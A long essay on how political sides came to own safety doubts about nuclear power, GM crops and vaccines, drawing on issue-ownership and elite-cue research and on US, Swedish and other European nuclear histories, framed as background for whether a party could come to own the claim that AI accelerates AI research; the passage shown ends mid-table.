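# How political sides came to own doubts about nuclear power, genetically modified crops and vaccines, and what this implies for claims of AI acceleration

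## What it means for a political side to own a technology risk

A political side owns a technology risk when the public associates that side with warning about the risk and its supporters believe in the risk more than the other side's supporters do. Since 1945, doubts about the safety of nuclear power, genetically modified crops and vaccines have belonged to the left in some places and decades, to the right in others, and to neither side in others. A side could also come to own the AI acceleration claim, which holds that AI systems are speeding up AI research, so that each advance speeds up the next or soon will. Politicians, company heads and scientists are already making and disputing this claim, and it is an open question whether those who speak early can determine which side comes to believe it.

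Americans' doubts about vaccines now divide by party, but their doubts about genetically modified food did not in 2016. Pew Research Center's *The New Food Fights* (2016) found that 39% of Republicans and 40% of Democrats thought genetically modified foods were worse for health than other foods. Gallup (2024) found that 32% of Republicans and 5% of Democrats thought vaccines were more dangerous than the diseases they are meant to prevent. Much of the vaccine division is recent. The share of Republicans who told Pew Research Center that the benefits of the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine outweigh its risks has dropped from 91% in 2016 to 78%, while 92% of Democrats hold that view. Both products go into the body, large companies sell both, and scientific bodies vouch for both, so nothing obvious about the technologies explains why only the doubts about vaccines became partisan.

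The partisan gap is the difference between the two parties' shares, which is 27 percentage points on Gallup's question. The choice of question matters because safety doubt (the belief that a technology is unsafe) is narrower than opposition to a policy. In the Gallup poll, 62% of Republicans denied that vaccines are more dangerous than the diseases they prevent, yet 58% wanted the government to stay out of requiring them for children. These figures add up to 120%, so at least 20% of Republicans held both views.

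### Campaigners, party elites and the public

Ownership can exist among campaigners, party elites or the mass public without existing among all three. Campaigners are people who organise against a technology. Elites are people whose public statements reach many others, such as politicians, company heads, scientists, journalists and campaign leaders. Party elites are those who speak for a party. The mass public is everyone else, and only surveys show what they think.

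In the United States, opposition to genetically modified crops belonged to the left among campaigners but not among the public. The journalist William Saletan had described this opposition in *Slate* as a leftist war on science. Josh Rosenau of the National Center for Science Education, which defends the teaching of evolution in American schools, replied in *When Is A War on Science Partisan?*. He did not dispute Saletan's point that the loudest opponents were on the left, but he looked at public opinion in the 2006 General Social Survey, a large American survey. One in three liberals said they would not eat modified food, and the share of conservatives was practically the same. Refusal was more closely related to prayer than to ideology. Among those who prayed daily, 38% would refuse the food, compared with 18% of those who prayed less. Rosenau concluded that either Greenpeace sways conservative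 Republicans as much as liberal Democrats or it has hardly swayed the public at all, and he thought the latter far more plausible.

Saletan's phrase is an example of political coding, the public's recognition of a position as left or right, whether or not opinion differs by party. A position can be coded as left or right well before opinion divides along party lines. Elites can also divide while voters pay little attention, which is roughly how Saunders, in *AIPolitics 18*, describes AI in the United States in May 2026. He finds factions for and against AI in both parties, and he warns that his analysis covers politicians, policy staff and donors, because voters rank AI far below inflation or immigration. On his account, neither party owns doubts about AI, even among elites.

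### Issue ownership, issue evolution and elite cues

The word "ownership" comes from the study of elections. *Issue Ownership in Presidential Elections, with a 1980 Case-Study* (Petrocik 1996) argued that candidates stress the issues on which they have an advantage, and that voters support the candidate whose party has a reputation for handling their concerns more competently. Americans tend to name Republicans as better on crime and national security, and Democrats as better on education and the environment. *Partisan Priorities* (Egan 2013) found that parties in power give the issues they own priority in lawmaking and spending, but don't perform better on those issues or offer more popular policies. Parties can also lose an issue, as Green and Jennings show with decades of opinion data from five countries.

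Scholars usually measure issue ownership by asking which party is best at handling an issue. *What Is Issue Ownership and How Should We Measure It?* criticises both the definition and the measure as unclear. Owning a risk is different from being seen as the best at handling an issue, because a party can own the fear of nuclear reactors even if nobody thinks it would run them well.

Carmines and Stimson (1986), in *On the Structure and Sequence of Issue Evolution*, used racial desegregation to study how an issue comes to divide parties. In 1945 Republicans in Congress voted more liberally on race than Democrats did, but by 1980 Democrats voted more liberally. Carmines and Stimson proposed that such a change, which they called issue evolution, happens in steps. Politicians shift first, and then the public notices. People who care about the issue come to like one party more and the other less,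 and eventually the parties' supporters hold different opinions.

The dates fit this account. Senate votes began to shift sharply in 1959. In a 1960 survey on which party was more likely to secure fair treatment for Black Americans in jobs and housing, 22.7% named the Democrats, 21.3% named the Republicans, and 55.9% saw no difference. The opinions of party supporters first moved notably in 1963, and in the statistical model changes in the Senate led changes in the public by four years. Once the model included people's feelings towards the parties, the Senate votes had no separate effect, as one would expect if they influenced the public through those feelings. Carmines and Stimson did not conclude that politicians were in control, because leaders send out far more signals than voters can heed, and most go unheeded. The outcome is "almost unknowable" in advance, however inevitable it looks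 later.

Such a signal is called a cue. It indicates where a party or trusted figure stands, and people use it to form their own opinion. The best-known theory of cues comes from John Zaller's 1992 book *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*. Zaller argued that people take in political messages to the extent that they pay attention, accept the ones that suit their loyalties, and answer survey questions from whatever then comes to mind. According to an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture, it follows that when elites agree, support for their position rises with political awareness, and when they disagree, the most aware people are the most polarized. Opinion on the Vietnam War is unusually clear evidence for this. Between 1964 and 1966, moderately informed liberals grew more favourable to the war because the pro-war message was still the stronger one, while highly informed liberals picked up the new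 antiwar message and turned against the war. These opposite shifts would be hard to explain if people had slowly reasoned their way to a position from their values.

*What Nature and Origins Leaves Out* (Zaller 2012) kept the model and withdrew much of the account around it. His earlier book had traced new partisan positions to scientifically minded experts, but Zaller now thought that interest groups, activists and political intellectuals mattered more. He also conceded that politicians often choose their cues by guessing what voters will want at the next election. This is a serious concession, because such cues are partly an effect of public opinion.

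### Values, coalitions and sequence

These theories do not explain why one side rather than the other takes up a given doubt. One explanation is that the doubt fits that side's values. Egalitarians, who dislike large inequalities of wealth and power, distrust big industry, so they should be quicker to doubt the safety of what it builds and sells. If this explanation is right, the same side should own a risk wherever left and right stand for the same values, and for as long as they do. Voters on the two sides should also differ somewhat over the risk before any politician has spoken about it.

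There is decent evidence that broad values matter. Nisbet and Markowitz (2014), in *Understanding Public Opinion in Debates over Biomedical Research*, pooled eight surveys of 8,015 Americans from 2002 to 2010. General beliefs about science, such as optimism about its benefits or worry about its conflict with traditional values, influenced support for embryonic stem cell research more than party did. But more than one value bears on most technologies. NCSE's Rosenau points to research in which conservatives feel disgust more easily than liberals and give it more moral weight, and foreign DNA in food looks like a clear case of impurity. An analyst could therefore predict opposition to modified crops from the left, based on distrust of industry, or from the right, based on concern for purity. If the analyst picks the value after seeing the result, they can explain opposition from either side,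 or equal opposition from both.

Another explanation is that parties take positions that serve the interests of their coalitions. Parties are alliances of organised groups, such as unions, farmers and firms, with jobs, profits or causes at stake. Zaller calls the activists and interest groups among them policy demanders, and uses abortion as his example. Feminists won a place in the Democratic Party over the resistance of union leaders and some civil-rights leaders, and from 1976 they could ensure that its presidential nominees supported abortion rights. From the 1980s, religious conservatives did the equivalent in the Republican Party, whose libertarians had shown little interest in restricting abortion. If coalitions also decide which party owns a risk, a party whose unions build nuclear power stations should hesitate to call them dangerous, a party of farmers who plant genetically modified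 seed should defend it, and ownership of a risk should shift when an important group changes party.

The last explanation is the order in which people take positions. An early mover, meaning a person or group that takes a public position on a technology before most people have an opinion, can link that position to a political side. Allies then adopt it, opponents reject it, and each new statement makes the next person's position easier to predict. The outcome is path dependent, meaning that it depends on the order of earlier events, and a different first speaker could have led to a different result. If this explanation is right, there should be little or no gap between political sides before leaders speak. The gap should open afterwards and be widest among people who follow politics closely.

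Stem cell research partly fits that description. In 2001 Republican leaders disagreed about federal funding for embryonic research, and Nisbet and Markowitz report that party affiliation had no significant effect on public support in surveys from 2001 to 2003. Democratic strategists then used the issue against Republicans in the 2004 campaign. The share of registered voters who knew that John Kerry favoured funding rose from 43% to 68% between September and October. In surveys after the election, party affiliation had become a substantial predictor of opinion.

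Cues seem to have opened the gap there, but that does not show that they determined its direction. The religious groups that opposed the research already had allies among Republican leaders, and few people would have expected the parties to end up the other way round. Elites may well be able to turn a latent difference into a partisan one without being able to reverse it. Only a reversal would show that the order in which people spoke decided the outcome.

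### Why a partisan gap is not enough

All three explanations lead to a gap, so finding a gap does not favour any of them. In a 2008 survey that Zaller uses as evidence, well-informed Democrats and Republicans disagreed in the expected direction on taxes, Iraq, global warming, abortion and handguns. He thinks this is mostly cue-taking, but he grants that a survey taken at one point in time fits several mechanisms, including one in which informed people reason from their own values to similar conclusions.

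Even a gap that widens over time doesn't show whether people changed their opinions to fit their party or switched to a party that shared their opinions. Both are forms of sorting, the process by which people with the same opinion on an issue come to be in the same party. Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels, whose work Zaller discusses, compared answers from 1982 and 1997 in a study that followed the same people. The correlation between party and abortion attitudes rose from 0.07 to 0.22, and among the best informed from 0.04 to 0.36. Women, who on average knew and cared more about the issue, were more likely than men to switch party, while men were more likely to change their opinions.

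Saunders has argued since the 1990s, with Alan Abramowitz, that American realignment ran from the bottom up at least as much as from the top down. In their account, party leaders made their positions clear, and voters moved to the party that already suited them. For AI, Saunders concludes that leaders will define the issue if they drive the process, but that if voters sort themselves, their existing commitments about technology and regulation will define it, whoever is running policy.

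Gaps between the parties can also be temporary. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to call the federal deficit an important problem in 2007, under George W. Bush, but by 2011, under Barack Obama, Republicans were more likely to. In *The Dynamics of Public Opinion*, Atkinson, Coggins and colleagues find that opinion on many issues moves in cycles with control of the White House. These are issues on which the parties regularly take opposing positions. Opinion follows other patterns where the parties give no cues.

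### Tests of contingency

The simplest way to test whether a risk could have had a different owner is to look for one that opposite sides own in different countries. A technology's dangers are much the same on either side of a border, so a difference in ownership has to come from politics or history. Dan Kahan, who studies how cultural affiliation shapes views of risk and whom Rosenau quotes, observed that interest groups kept failing to reproduce in America the cultural conflict over modified food that exists in Europe. That is a weaker contrast than opposite owners, but it also raises the question of why countries differ, and the reason may not be accident. Germany, Austria and Poland are the European countries least supportive of embryo research, and Nisbet and Markowitz connect this with the memory of Nazi medicine, which affects Catholics and Protestants alike. Coalitions also differ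 between countries. The comparison therefore supports the sequence explanation only if the countries have similar historical memories and coalitions but differ in who spoke first.

Studying a change of owner within one country removes some of that trouble. Desegregation is the model case, and it is strong evidence against any fixed match between a party and a position. It is weaker evidence against coalition interest, because the Senate's first sharp movement in 1959 came just after an election in which liberal Democrats had replaced many racially liberal northern Republicans. The parties had therefore changed their members as well as their message. As the example of the deficit shows, a reversal should last longer than one presidency before anyone draws firm conclusions from it.

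In an experiment, researchers can start the same question several times, which is impossible with historical cases. They put an unfamiliar issue to several separate groups with the same mix of party supporters, let people see how earlier members of their own group answered, and check whether the same party ends up on the same side each time. If the sides swap from group to group, values and coalitions cannot explain which party took which side, since every group began with the same ones. These experiments provide the most direct evidence on sequence, but they are also the furthest from real politics, because participants have minutes instead of years and no union, church or company is trying to change their minds.

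## Nuclear power in the United States, 1945–1986

Democrats and Republicans first argued about nuclear power in the 1950s, over who should build reactors. Hardly anyone in either party opposed building them. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 had made the technology a government monopoly under a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission. A new act in 1954 let private companies own and run reactors under licence. Many Democrats favoured public power, in which the government generates electricity in competition with private utilities, as the Tennessee Valley Authority had done since the 1930s. In 1956 two of them, Senator Albert Gore Sr. of Tennessee and Representative Chet Holifield of California, proposed that the commission build several large reactors itself. President Eisenhower's administration wanted private utilities to build reactors instead. The Gore-Holifield bill passed the Senate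 and narrowly failed in the House. Its sponsors complained that the country was getting reactors too slowly under the Republicans.

Labour unions brought safety into this quarrel early. In 1956 the commission permitted a group of companies led by Detroit Edison to build the Fermi reactor, an experimental breeder (a reactor that makes more fuel than it uses), on Lake Erie south of Detroit, despite its own safety advisers' reservations. The United Auto Workers and other unions challenged the permit. A federal appeals court agreed with them in 1960, but the Supreme Court restored the permit in 1961. These unions did not oppose nuclear power itself, and they favoured a large federal programme. The Fermi plant was the showpiece of the private programme that they and the public-power Democrats disliked, so it is hard to separate their fear of an accident from their position on ownership.

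Conservationists had no settled view either. In 1966 the directors of the Sierra Club, a California-based conservation society, accepted a nuclear plant at Diablo Canyon because building there would spare the Nipomo Dunes further down the coast. Members upheld the decision in a ballot the next year, after arguing more about landscape than radiation. David Brower, the club's executive director, fought the decision, left in 1969 and founded Friends of the Earth, which opposed nuclear power. The Sierra Club's directors called for a halt to new reactors in 1974. In 1966 there was little basis for predicting which party would come to own doubts about reactors.

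### From experts to the public

De Kirby and Nordhaus argue in *Nuclear Cognition* that elites divided over reactors in the 1960s and 1970s, and that this caused the public to divide too. They wrote for the Breakthrough Institute, a research group that favours nuclear power, partly to advise supporters of the technology on how to win people over. Their chronology comes from the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, who traced the dispute from before 1965 to 1979. Opponents began by publicising the doubts of a minority of experts. News coverage then increased and became more critical, Congress and the courts took up the issue, and public opinion changed last. Baumgartner and Jones call this a change of venue, because people who were losing the argument among officials and engineers sought another forum for it.

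Dissenting scientists made the change of venue possible. Many were life scientists at universities, and others were physical scientists who had broken with the Cold War consensus over the testing and spread of nuclear weapons. The best-known of them, the biologist Barry Commoner, told a rally in 1979 that electric utilities and oil companies "decide whether we get radiation with our power". In 1978, the activist Jerry Mander had written that anyone who accepted nuclear plants also had to accept the scientific, industrial and military elite that ran them. De Kirby and Nordhaus conclude that the scientists did little to teach people about reactors and instead lent their authority to a criticism of corporate power.

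A simpler explanation is that biologists knew more than engineers about what radiation does to living things. De Kirby and Nordhaus cite studies that count somewhat against this. The studies find that fear of nuclear power rises with distance from the technology. Scientists and engineers in general judge it riskier than nuclear specialists do, and university scientists judge it riskier than scientists at federal or private laboratories. But employment could explain this pattern as well as knowledge could, because people who fear reactors seldom choose to build them and those who do build them have reasons to think them safe.

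Consumer campaigners gave the opposition a national organisation. Ralph Nader, known for attacking the safety of American cars, brought local groups together in 1974 at a conference called Critical Mass. He objected to private utilities passing their costs and dangers on to their customers, a complaint that a public-power Democrat of 1956 would have recognised.

Two years later California voted on Proposition 15, which would have restricted nuclear plants unless the legislature approved their safety systems and waste disposal and their operators accepted full liability for accidents. Early in 1976 three engineers resigned from General Electric's reactor division to work for the Proposition 15 campaign. The Vermont Yankee plant closed because of a flaw in a safety system, and a federal safety engineer at Indian Point in New York resigned and declared all reactors unsafe. These events were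 a good test of whether dissenting experts could quickly change public opinion. Rankin, Melber and colleagues (1981), who gathered 228 surveys for the Department of Energy in *Nuclear Power and the Public*, found that support for new plants dropped in the Harris poll of April 1976 but not in a Cambridge Reports poll taken the same month. They suspected that a sampling accident explained the difference.

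Californians rejected Proposition 15 by about two to one, and voters in six other states rejected similar measures that November. For *Evaluating nuclear power*, Hensler and Hensler (1979) interviewed a random sample of Californians in two rounds. Most knew very little about nuclear plants, and their knowledge had almost no bearing on whether they approved of them. Opponents had a consistent set of beliefs about danger, and the belief most closely related to people's overall judgement was that radioactive waste would harm future generations. Hensler and Hensler found no strong link between opposition and social background, and opposition was apparently not part of an ideology that covered other issues.

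That finding matters because California had just been through an intense public campaign over nuclear power. Commoner and Mander opposed reactors as part of a general case against concentrated power. Many Californians seem to have opposed reactors without accepting that general case, or perhaps without having heard it. Activists on the left had already adopted the cause, but the wider public had not yet split over it between left and right.

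### The parties take positions

The platforms that the parties adopt at their national conventions, which state their policies, show fairly closely when the partisan split began. In 1956 the Democrats promised to speed up civilian atomic power by building demonstration reactors. Their 1972 platform still included new kinds of nuclear power among the energy sources that government should help develop. In 1976 the Democrats wanted to keep dependence on nuclear power to the minimum necessary and to tighten safety standards, while the Republicans called for its accelerated use. In 1980 the Democrats promised to retire nuclear plants in an orderly way as alternative fuels became available, while the Republicans again called for faster growth.

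Both parties kept these positions in their 1984 and 1988 platforms. In 1984 the Democrats condemned President Reagan for promoting and subsidising nuclear power, and the Republicans promised to remove regulations that slowed the opening of plants. In 1988 the Democrats still wanted to rely less on nuclear power, and the Republicans wanted standard designs that would make plants cheaper to build. The platforms first diverged in 1976, three years before the accident at Three Mile Island, and by 1980 the parties had opposite aims. The Democrats changed their position more than the Republicans, who had favoured privately owned reactors from the start and continued to do so.

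The Democratic turn against nuclear power was still incomplete under Jimmy Carter. Carter had served in the Navy's nuclear submarine programme, and in the 1976 campaign he called nuclear power a last resort. In 1977 he halted plans for the commercial reprocessing of spent fuel and tried to cancel the Clinch River breeder reactor in Tennessee, mainly because he feared the spread of material that could be used in bombs. But he also wanted regulators to license ordinary reactors faster, and after Three Mile Island he rejected demands to give up nuclear power. Jerry Brown, the governor of California, ran against him for the 1980 nomination as an open opponent of the technology. The Democratic platform that year promised to retire nuclear plants, though Carter was still defending them.

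Reagan sent a clearer signal. According to De Kirby and Nordhaus, his administration raised spending on nuclear energy by nearly 40% while cutting the budgets for solar power and conservation by two-thirds and cutting deeply into almost every other federal energy programme. They think such cues "almost certainly" increased support for nuclear power among Republican voters, and that conservatives also reacted against the liberals and environmentalists who opposed it. This is a plausible inference, but the party gap they chart begins in 2008, two decades after Reagan left office.

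### What happened to public support

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost its cooling water and part of its core melted. Pollsters had been asking about nuclear power for years, so their polls allow a comparison of opinion before and after the accident. The table gives Rankin and colleagues' averages from two national series, and a separate series of polls on local plants.

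| Question | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Build more nuclear plants (Cambridge Reports) | 51.3% for, 29.8% against (1975 to early 1979) | 44.7% for, 39.6% against (after the accident, to June 1981) |
| Build more nuclear plants in the United States (Harris) | 56.5% for, 26.2% against (before the accident) | 49.1% for, 41.8% against (after the accident) |
| Build a nuclear plant in your area | 57% for, 25% against (1971) | 28% for, 63% against (1980) |

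In the two national poll series, support for new nuclear plants was between 50% and 60% in the mid-1970s. The common account of the period overstates how many Americans were in favour. De Kirby and Nordhaus, for example, write that surveys before 1977–78 consistently found 70–80% support for nuclear energy. Part of the gap comes from people with no opinion, who made up nearly a fifth of those polled. Among people who took a side, support averaged 69% in the Harris polls and 63% in the Cambridge ones. Question wording probably explains some of the rest, since De Kirby and Nordhaus point out that support rises noticeably when a question mentions generating electricity.

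Sources also disagree about when support began to fall. De Kirby and Nordhaus warn against attributing too much of the decline to accidents, because support had already fallen by 10 to 20 points in the decade before Three Mile Island. Rankin and colleagues tested the two national series for a trend in the years just before the accident and found none. Support for a nearby plant did fall in those years, from 55% in 1975 to 43% in 1978 in one firm's polls, so local support apparently declined before general support did.

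After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, opposition to new nuclear plants grew more than support shrank, because many undecided people turned against them. The undecided share in Harris polls fell from 17% to 9%. Two years later, men's support had almost recovered, but women's had not. Only a minority wanted to close every plant, as activists did. Their share was 25% just after the accident and no higher than 20% in the next eight polls, through the end of 1980. That year, voters in Maine, Missouri and South Dakota rejected measures that would have severely limited nuclear power, and only Oregon's voters passed one.

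Energy prices, which had nothing to do with either party's message, also affected opinion. The political scientist Eric Smith, whose work De Kirby and Nordhaus summarise, studied surveys from 1977 to 1988 and found that, after allowing for Three Mile Island, support for new nuclear plants rose and fell with inflation and the price of petrol. Oil prices fell sharply in the 1980s, and some polls from the middle and later years of the decade put support for nuclear power below 40%. After the Chernobyl disaster in April 1986, Gallup found that 73% of Americans would oppose a nuclear plant in their area, up from 45% in 1976 and 60% in 1979. De Kirby and Nordhaus doubt that Chernobyl caused the decline, because support fell more in the few years before it than afterwards.

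These figures don't show whether Democrats moved more than Republicans. Rankin and colleagues analysed opinion by sex, education, income, occupation, age and region, but not by party. Researchers at the time were struck by the difference between men and women. In the mid-1970s, 65% of men and 46% of women supported nuclear power. *Nuclear reactions*, a review of survey evidence written after Three Mile Island, concluded that most demographic factors other than gender had only a modest influence.

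The claim that elites divided before voters therefore depends on comparing different kinds of evidence. Activists had turned against reactors by the early 1970s and the party platforms diverged in 1976, while Californian voters in the same period did not divide along ideological lines. This is decent evidence that elites divided first, and Carmines and Stimson found the same order for race. But the nuclear power surveys do not show how far behind voters were, or whether they changed their opinions or their party.

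### Did fear of reactors stand in for criticism of society?

One theory of why opposition to nuclear power settled on the left is that certain elites' concern about the risks of new technologies partly stands in for ideological criticism of American society. Rothman and Lichter (1987) proposed this in *Elite Ideology and Risk Perception in Nuclear Energy Policy*, using surveys of leadership groups, scientists and journalists and a study of news coverage. They argued that leaders' ideology influences their view of the risk, that journalists' ideology influences their reporting of it, and that this reporting leads the public to misjudge what scientists believe. They linked the public's declining support for nuclear power to the environmental movement that had grown up in the 1960s and 1970s.

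Leaders differed sharply over nuclear power, according to *Nuclear Power* (1983), another publication from the same research project. In October 1980 Cohen and Lichter sent a questionnaire to 472 people with influence over nuclear policy. The 274 who replied came from the nuclear industry, finance, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (which had taken over reactor regulation), other government agencies, Congress, outside experts, and environmental and antinuclear groups. Among industry leaders, 93% wanted to develop nuclear power rapidly, as did 69% of outside experts. All 12 activist leaders wanted to stop development, and two-thirds of them would also have dismantled existing plants. All 12 said the risks were unacceptable, as did one in eight outside experts, one in four respondents from Congress and three in eight regulators outside the commission.

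Cohen and Lichter saw a hint of the surrogate effect in how little the activists distinguished between dangers. Most activists rated 11 of 13 possible problems, from plant design to sabotage, as very serious. Among activists, 83% rated accidental releases of radioactivity as very serious, while no other group exceeded 15%. Cohen and Lichter suggested that the activists may have listed the dangers because they opposed the technology, rather than opposed it because of the dangers. All the activists called environmental considerations very important to their judgements, and 83% said the same of moral ones, whereas industry leaders put engineering and cost first.

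This is thin support for the theory. Twelve people who led organisations that fought nuclear power were bound to agree that it was dangerous, and they may have taken those jobs because they had concluded that it was. The same inference could be drawn about industry leaders, since the fact that only 2% of them found the risks unacceptable could equally result from their commitment to the technology. Cohen and Lichter's published results include no measure of ideology, because the questions were about energy, risk and who should make decisions. They surveyed leading Democrats and Republicans in Congress, 27% of whom responded, but reported them as a single group, so the results do not show whether the parties' leaders disagreed.

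The evidence on news coverage is stronger. In *Whose 'expert' views on nuclear power?*, published in The Christian Science Monitor just after Chernobyl, Lichter and Rothman described a poll of 1,000 leading scientists and engineers chosen at random from *Who's Who* listings. These experts judged American plants safe by about six to one, and two-thirds were willing to live near a reactor. Scientists who opposed nuclear power were less likely than others to write for academic journals and much more likely to write popular articles. In coverage of nuclear safety from 1970 to 1983, antinuclear stories outnumbered pronuclear ones by two to one on network television and in the leading newsmagazines. Among the experts cited, critics outnumbered supporters by more than two to one in the newsmagazines and by five to one on television.

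Readers and viewers could easily have concluded that most scientists thought reactors unsafe. Journalists' ideology may not have been the reason. Reporters look for conflict and danger whatever their politics, and the coverage became more negative after a real accident. De Kirby and Nordhaus cite research finding that news coverage mostly follows cues from other elites. If that is right, the scientists and campaigners who sought publicity shaped the news, and journalists' opinions mattered less than Rothman and Lichter believed.

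The theory met criticism within a year. *Is Opposition to Nuclear Energy an Ideological Critique?* (Helm, Rothman and Lichter, 1988) is a debate in the *American Political Science Review* between Charles Helm, who was sceptical of the theory, and its two proponents. By then the theory included a stronger claim, that elites in the media and in public-interest groups misrepresent the dangers of nuclear energy as a substitute for criticising liberal capitalism more directly. Evidence that ideology influences how people see risk would not be enough to establish this. Leading opponents also had no need of a substitute, because they made their political criticism openly, alongside their warnings about the danger. Commoner named the utilities and oil companies at a public rally, and Mander attacked the industrial and military elite in print.

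A survey from the same years suggests that concern about pollution separated the two sides more than general discontent with society did. *Social Issues and Energy Alternatives* (Lindell, Earle and Perry, 1980) surveyed members of 17 organisations, from antinuclear campaigns to utility employees, and sorted the organisations into six clusters by their answers about energy. Respondents also rated the importance of ten social issues. Opponents of nuclear power gave higher ratings to the environment and social justice, and supporters to crime and the economy, which fits Rothman and Lichter's theory. But the two sides differed most on environmental pollution, and opponents also saw significant risks in coal and oil. Opponents may have been using these technologies to criticise industry, or they may have worried more than other people about what industry puts into the air and water.

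Ideology may matter more to politicians' views of nuclear risk than to scientists'. In 1990 *Perceptions of Risk in the Management of Nuclear Wastes*, by Jenkins-Smith, Espey and colleagues, surveyed 98 state legislators and 1,011 scientists in Colorado and New Mexico, along with environmentalists, business people and members of the public. Political ideology was an important predictor of how risky the legislators thought nuclear waste was, but not of how risky the scientists thought it was. These data are later and cover only nuclear waste, but if the same was true of nuclear power in the 1970s, ideology would do more to explain why politicians took up the scientists' warnings than why the scientists issued them.

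### Values, interests and sequence

The best-developed explanation based on values uses cultural worldviews, people's general ideas about how society should work. Dan Kahan places people on two scales. The hierarchical-egalitarian scale measures how acceptable they find differences in rank and power, and the individualist-communitarian scale measures how far they think society should constrain the individual. According to De Kirby and Nordhaus's account of his findings, people with hierarchical and individualist views tend to dismiss environmental and nuclear risks because admitting them would cast doubt on markets and on the authorities they trust. Egalitarians and communitarians, who trust those institutions less, more readily believe in the risks. Kahan found that worldviews accounted for almost all of the differences in how men and women, and different racial groups, perceived these risks.

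If that also held in the 1970s, the 19-point gap between men and women would be a sign that values influenced opinion before the parties took sides. But researchers measured these worldviews decades later, long after the left had adopted the antinuclear cause. By then egalitarians had heard for years from people they trusted that reactors were dangerous, so the correlation could be a result of the political division as well as a cause. Hensler and Hensler, who interviewed voters in the 1970s, found little sign of a wider ideology.

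De Kirby and Nordhaus trace the link between egalitarian values and opposition to reactors to the 1970s, when environmentalists taught people to divide energy into two kinds. Sun and wind were clean, small and natural, and nobody could own them. Coal and oil were dirty and large, and companies dug them up and sold them. Reactors fit neither description, since they burn nothing and emit no smoke, yet are large, use mined fuel and belong to utilities. Much of the public came to class them with coal and oil. On this account, egalitarians opposed reactors only after somebody persuaded them that a reactor was the kind of thing they disliked.

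Distrust of private utilities led public-power Democrats to demand more reactors under public ownership in 1956, and led Nader and Commoner to demand fewer reactors two decades later. Conservative values didn't predict positions on nuclear power any better. A party of small government might have attacked the industry's dependence on federal research, federal regulation and a federal limit on liability for accidents, but Reagan spent more on nuclear power while he cut other energy programmes. Values help to explain why egalitarians were receptive to accusations that the utilities were endangering the public, but not why the Democrats went from wanting the government to build reactors faster to wanting to close them.

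Coalition interests explain some of that change. Utilities, reactor manufacturers and engineering firms were natural allies of the Republicans. In Lindell and colleagues' survey, the three business groups formed the second most pronuclear cluster. The most pronuclear cluster contained nuclear technologists, utility employees and a labour group from Massachusetts. The labour group's presence complicates a simple account of interests, because organised labour was part of the Democratic coalition and many of its members built power stations. Based on interests, one would expect a Democratic Party divided between unions and environmentalists, which describes Carter's position quite well. This division may also explain why the 1980 platform promised to retire plants only as alternatives appeared. The growth of environmental and consumer groups within the party, where neither had much influence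 in 1956, turned the party against nuclear power.

Dissenting experts and activists spoke first, the parties followed, and the public seems to have come later, which is consistent with the explanation from sequence. It is much harder to show that a different order would have led a different political side to adopt the doubts. The unions that challenged the Fermi reactor, the scientists who broke with the commission and the campaigners who gathered around Nader had little in common with the Republican Party. A Republican movement against reactors would have needed different early speakers with different allies, perhaps opponents of federal subsidy, and no such movement of any size appeared. Early speakers could plausibly have decided whether the left turned against nuclear power or remained divided over it, as the Sierra Club was in 1966. The American record gives much less reason to think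 that they could have led the right to oppose it instead.

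## Nuclear power in Europe, 1955–1990

In Sweden and Austria, Social Democratic governments were building reactors. In each country, a non-socialist party with many rural voters saw something to gain by objecting and turned doubts about nuclear power into a national contest. West German farmers who usually voted conservative occupied a reactor site years before the country's Social Democrats turned against nuclear power. In France the Socialists promised to limit the reactor programme and then continued it after they won. These sequences differed from the American one, in which doubts spread from activists on the left to the Democratic Party.

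### Sweden

All the Swedish parties supported parliament's decisions of 1970 and 1971 to build eleven reactors. *The Will of the People?* (Holmberg and Hedberg, 2017) reports that even environmentalists favoured nuclear power at first. The main alternative was to dam more rivers, and in 1967, after intense opposition, the government had given up a plan to dam the Vindel River.

The Centre Party broke this agreement in the spring of 1973. It had been a farmers' party until the late 1950s, and it grew from 9% of the vote to 25% in less than twenty years, partly by winning over workers from farming families. Hannes Alfvén, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist who had become a critic of reactors, had persuaded one of its MPs, Birgitta Hambraeus, that nuclear waste was a danger. The cause also suited the party's wider programme. *The 1976 Election* (Petersson, 1978) describes how the Centre combined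 opposition to reactors with energy conservation and a vision of small, self-sufficient communities.

By the spring of 1975 every Swedish party had taken a position on nuclear power. The Communists and the small Christian Democratic Party joined the Centre in opposing more reactors, while the Social Democrats, Conservatives and Liberals supported building more. On most issues Swedish parties line up from left to right, with the Centre and the Social Democrats next to each other near the middle, but on nuclear power these two were at opposite extremes.

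Holmberg and Hedberg (2013), in *Energy Opinion Compared Across Time and Space*, report that Centre and Social Democratic supporters had very similar attitudes to nuclear power in the polls of 1974. They separated only in the spring of 1975, after the other parties had replied to the Centre's 1973 declaration and the campaigns had begun. Centre supporters then turned against nuclear power, while most Social Democratic supporters came to favour it or continued to do so. Their values had not divided them over reactors before then, and the Centre's declaration was apparently not enough to do so either.

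Some of the gap probably came from people switching parties rather than changing their minds about reactors. Petersson found that 19% of voters switched parties between the 1973 and 1976 elections, and that the Centre gained voters from three other parties because of nuclear power.

In August 1976, a month before Sweden's election, nuclear power seemed almost forgotten as an issue. The Social Democrats avoided it because their own voters were split, and the Centre was trailing in the polls. On 25 August the Centre's leader, Thorbjörn Fälldin, declared that Sweden could dismantle all its nuclear plants by 1985 and that he would never join a government that started up another. Nuclear power dominated the rest of the campaign. The Centre recovered to finish one percentage point below its 1973 result, and the Social Democrats lost office after 44 years. Fälldin became prime minister in a coalition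 with the Conservatives and Liberals. Petersson considers resentment of bureaucracy and union proposals for the ownership of private companies equally important reasons for the Social Democrats' defeat.

The Conservatives and Liberals had said little about reactors during the campaign, to avoid disturbing the Centre's attack on the government. Once in office, they argued strongly for nuclear power and pressured Fälldin, who let a new reactor start up despite his promise. In polls by Sifo, opposition to nuclear power fell within six months from 58% to 31% among Conservative supporters and from 64% to 35% among Liberal supporters. Fälldin's broken promise had damaged the antinuclear cause among supporters of every party, but opinion changed most in the two parties whose leaders had just started arguing for nuclear power. Such a large change in six months is hard to explain by people switching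 parties.

The Swedish election studies asked people whether they were for or against nuclear power. The table uses Holmberg and Hedberg's figures to show the percentage in favour minus the percentage against, so a negative number means opponents outnumbered supporters.

| Supporters of | 1976 | 1979 | 1980 | 1985 | 1989 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communists | −30 | −60 | −58 | −47 | −23 |
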